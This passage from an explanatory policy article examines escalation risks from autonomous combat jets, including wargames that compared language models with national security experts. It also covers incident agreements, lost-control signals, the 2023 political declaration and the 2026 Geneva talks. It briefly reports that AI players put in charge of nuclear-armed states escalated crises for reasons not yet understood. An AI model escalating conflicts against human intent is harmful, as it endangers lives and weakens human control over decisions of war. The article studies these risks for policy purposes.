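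RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an enemy wants to de-escalate. But it also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. RAND called the study exploratory, and one game can reveal a plausible way for a crisis to go wrong but not how often that would happen.

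In a larger experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts with those of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the scenario, a new autonomous weapon misfires during a crisis over the Taiwan Strait and kills Chinese personnel. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in some of the actions they chose.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation. The cause could lie in the model, the instructions it receives or the design of the game, and each would need a different remedy.

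Both experiments are more relevant to AI that advises a government than to a combat policy, which flies a jet but does not choose whether to blockade a port or threaten nuclear war. In the game closest to Altmann and Sauer's scenario, two air forces' real policies would fly against each other at full speed while researchers measured how long people took to stop them. Rivals are unlikely to agree to it, but an air force could try it with policies from two of its own suppliers.

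### Rules for encounters

Rivals have agreed before on how their forces should behave when they meet. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous manoeuvres by ships and aircraft. CNAS reports that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, though Soviet ships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s.

The old rules do not always cover aircraft without crews. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone was lost. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

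CNAS proposes extending existing agreements between the United States and China to uncrewed systems. It also wants standard signals, including one for when an operator has lost control of an aircraft, and a ban on nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems. Horowitz suggests a separate autonomous incidents agreement, under which states would share information about the systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. He expects it to work best in peacetime and admits that nobody can see from outside how much autonomy a system has.

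A lost-control signal would be useful only if the other side believed it, and an attacker could send the same signal to gain a few seconds. Regular use in peacetime would make the signal more credible, because a state that sent false signals would soon not be believed when it sent honest ones.

Such agreements do little to stop a government that wants a fight. India and China agreed to limit weapons along their border, and their troops still killed each other there in 2020. But they fought with fists and clubs, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths. Rules for uncrewed jets might similarly keep an incident small even if they failed to prevent it.

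The United States could adopt some rules without waiting for China. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution thought this worthwhile even if China refused to agree or broke an agreement. That seems right for collision rules, which would put American jets at little disadvantage. It is less clear for rules about firing, because an enemy that knew American jets would hold fire for ten seconds could attack and exploit the delay.

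### Declarations and the Geneva talks

About 60 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It is a non-binding statement of good practice, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. The United States has not withdrawn it, but it appears to receive little attention now, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department organisation.

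President Biden and China's leader Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what it means in practice. The principle would also do little to reduce the danger if a government loosened its launch controls because it was losing an air war, since a frightened commander with permission to launch would still satisfy it.

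Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. Before a conference there in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

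The conference works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that on 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

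Rules agreed by 2028 would come before the US Air Force expects to have its 500 CCAs, so they could affect how it uses them. But the talks are mostly about protecting civilians and keeping human control over attacks. A treaty could do both and still allow two fleets of jets to patrol within missile range of each other. It might not cover the CCAs if the United States continues to call them semi-autonomous.

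Keeping the fleets apart would deal with the problem more directly, and CNAS suggests barring armed uncrewed systems from certain areas. Two patrols 500 kilometres apart, closing at 1,200 knots, would take about eight minutes to come within 200 kilometres, roughly the range at which a Pakistani missile hit an Indian Rafale in 2025. Commanders could use those minutes to call each other or order their jets to turn back. Such a gap might be possible over the open Pacific, but the Taiwan Strait is only about 180 kilometres wide.
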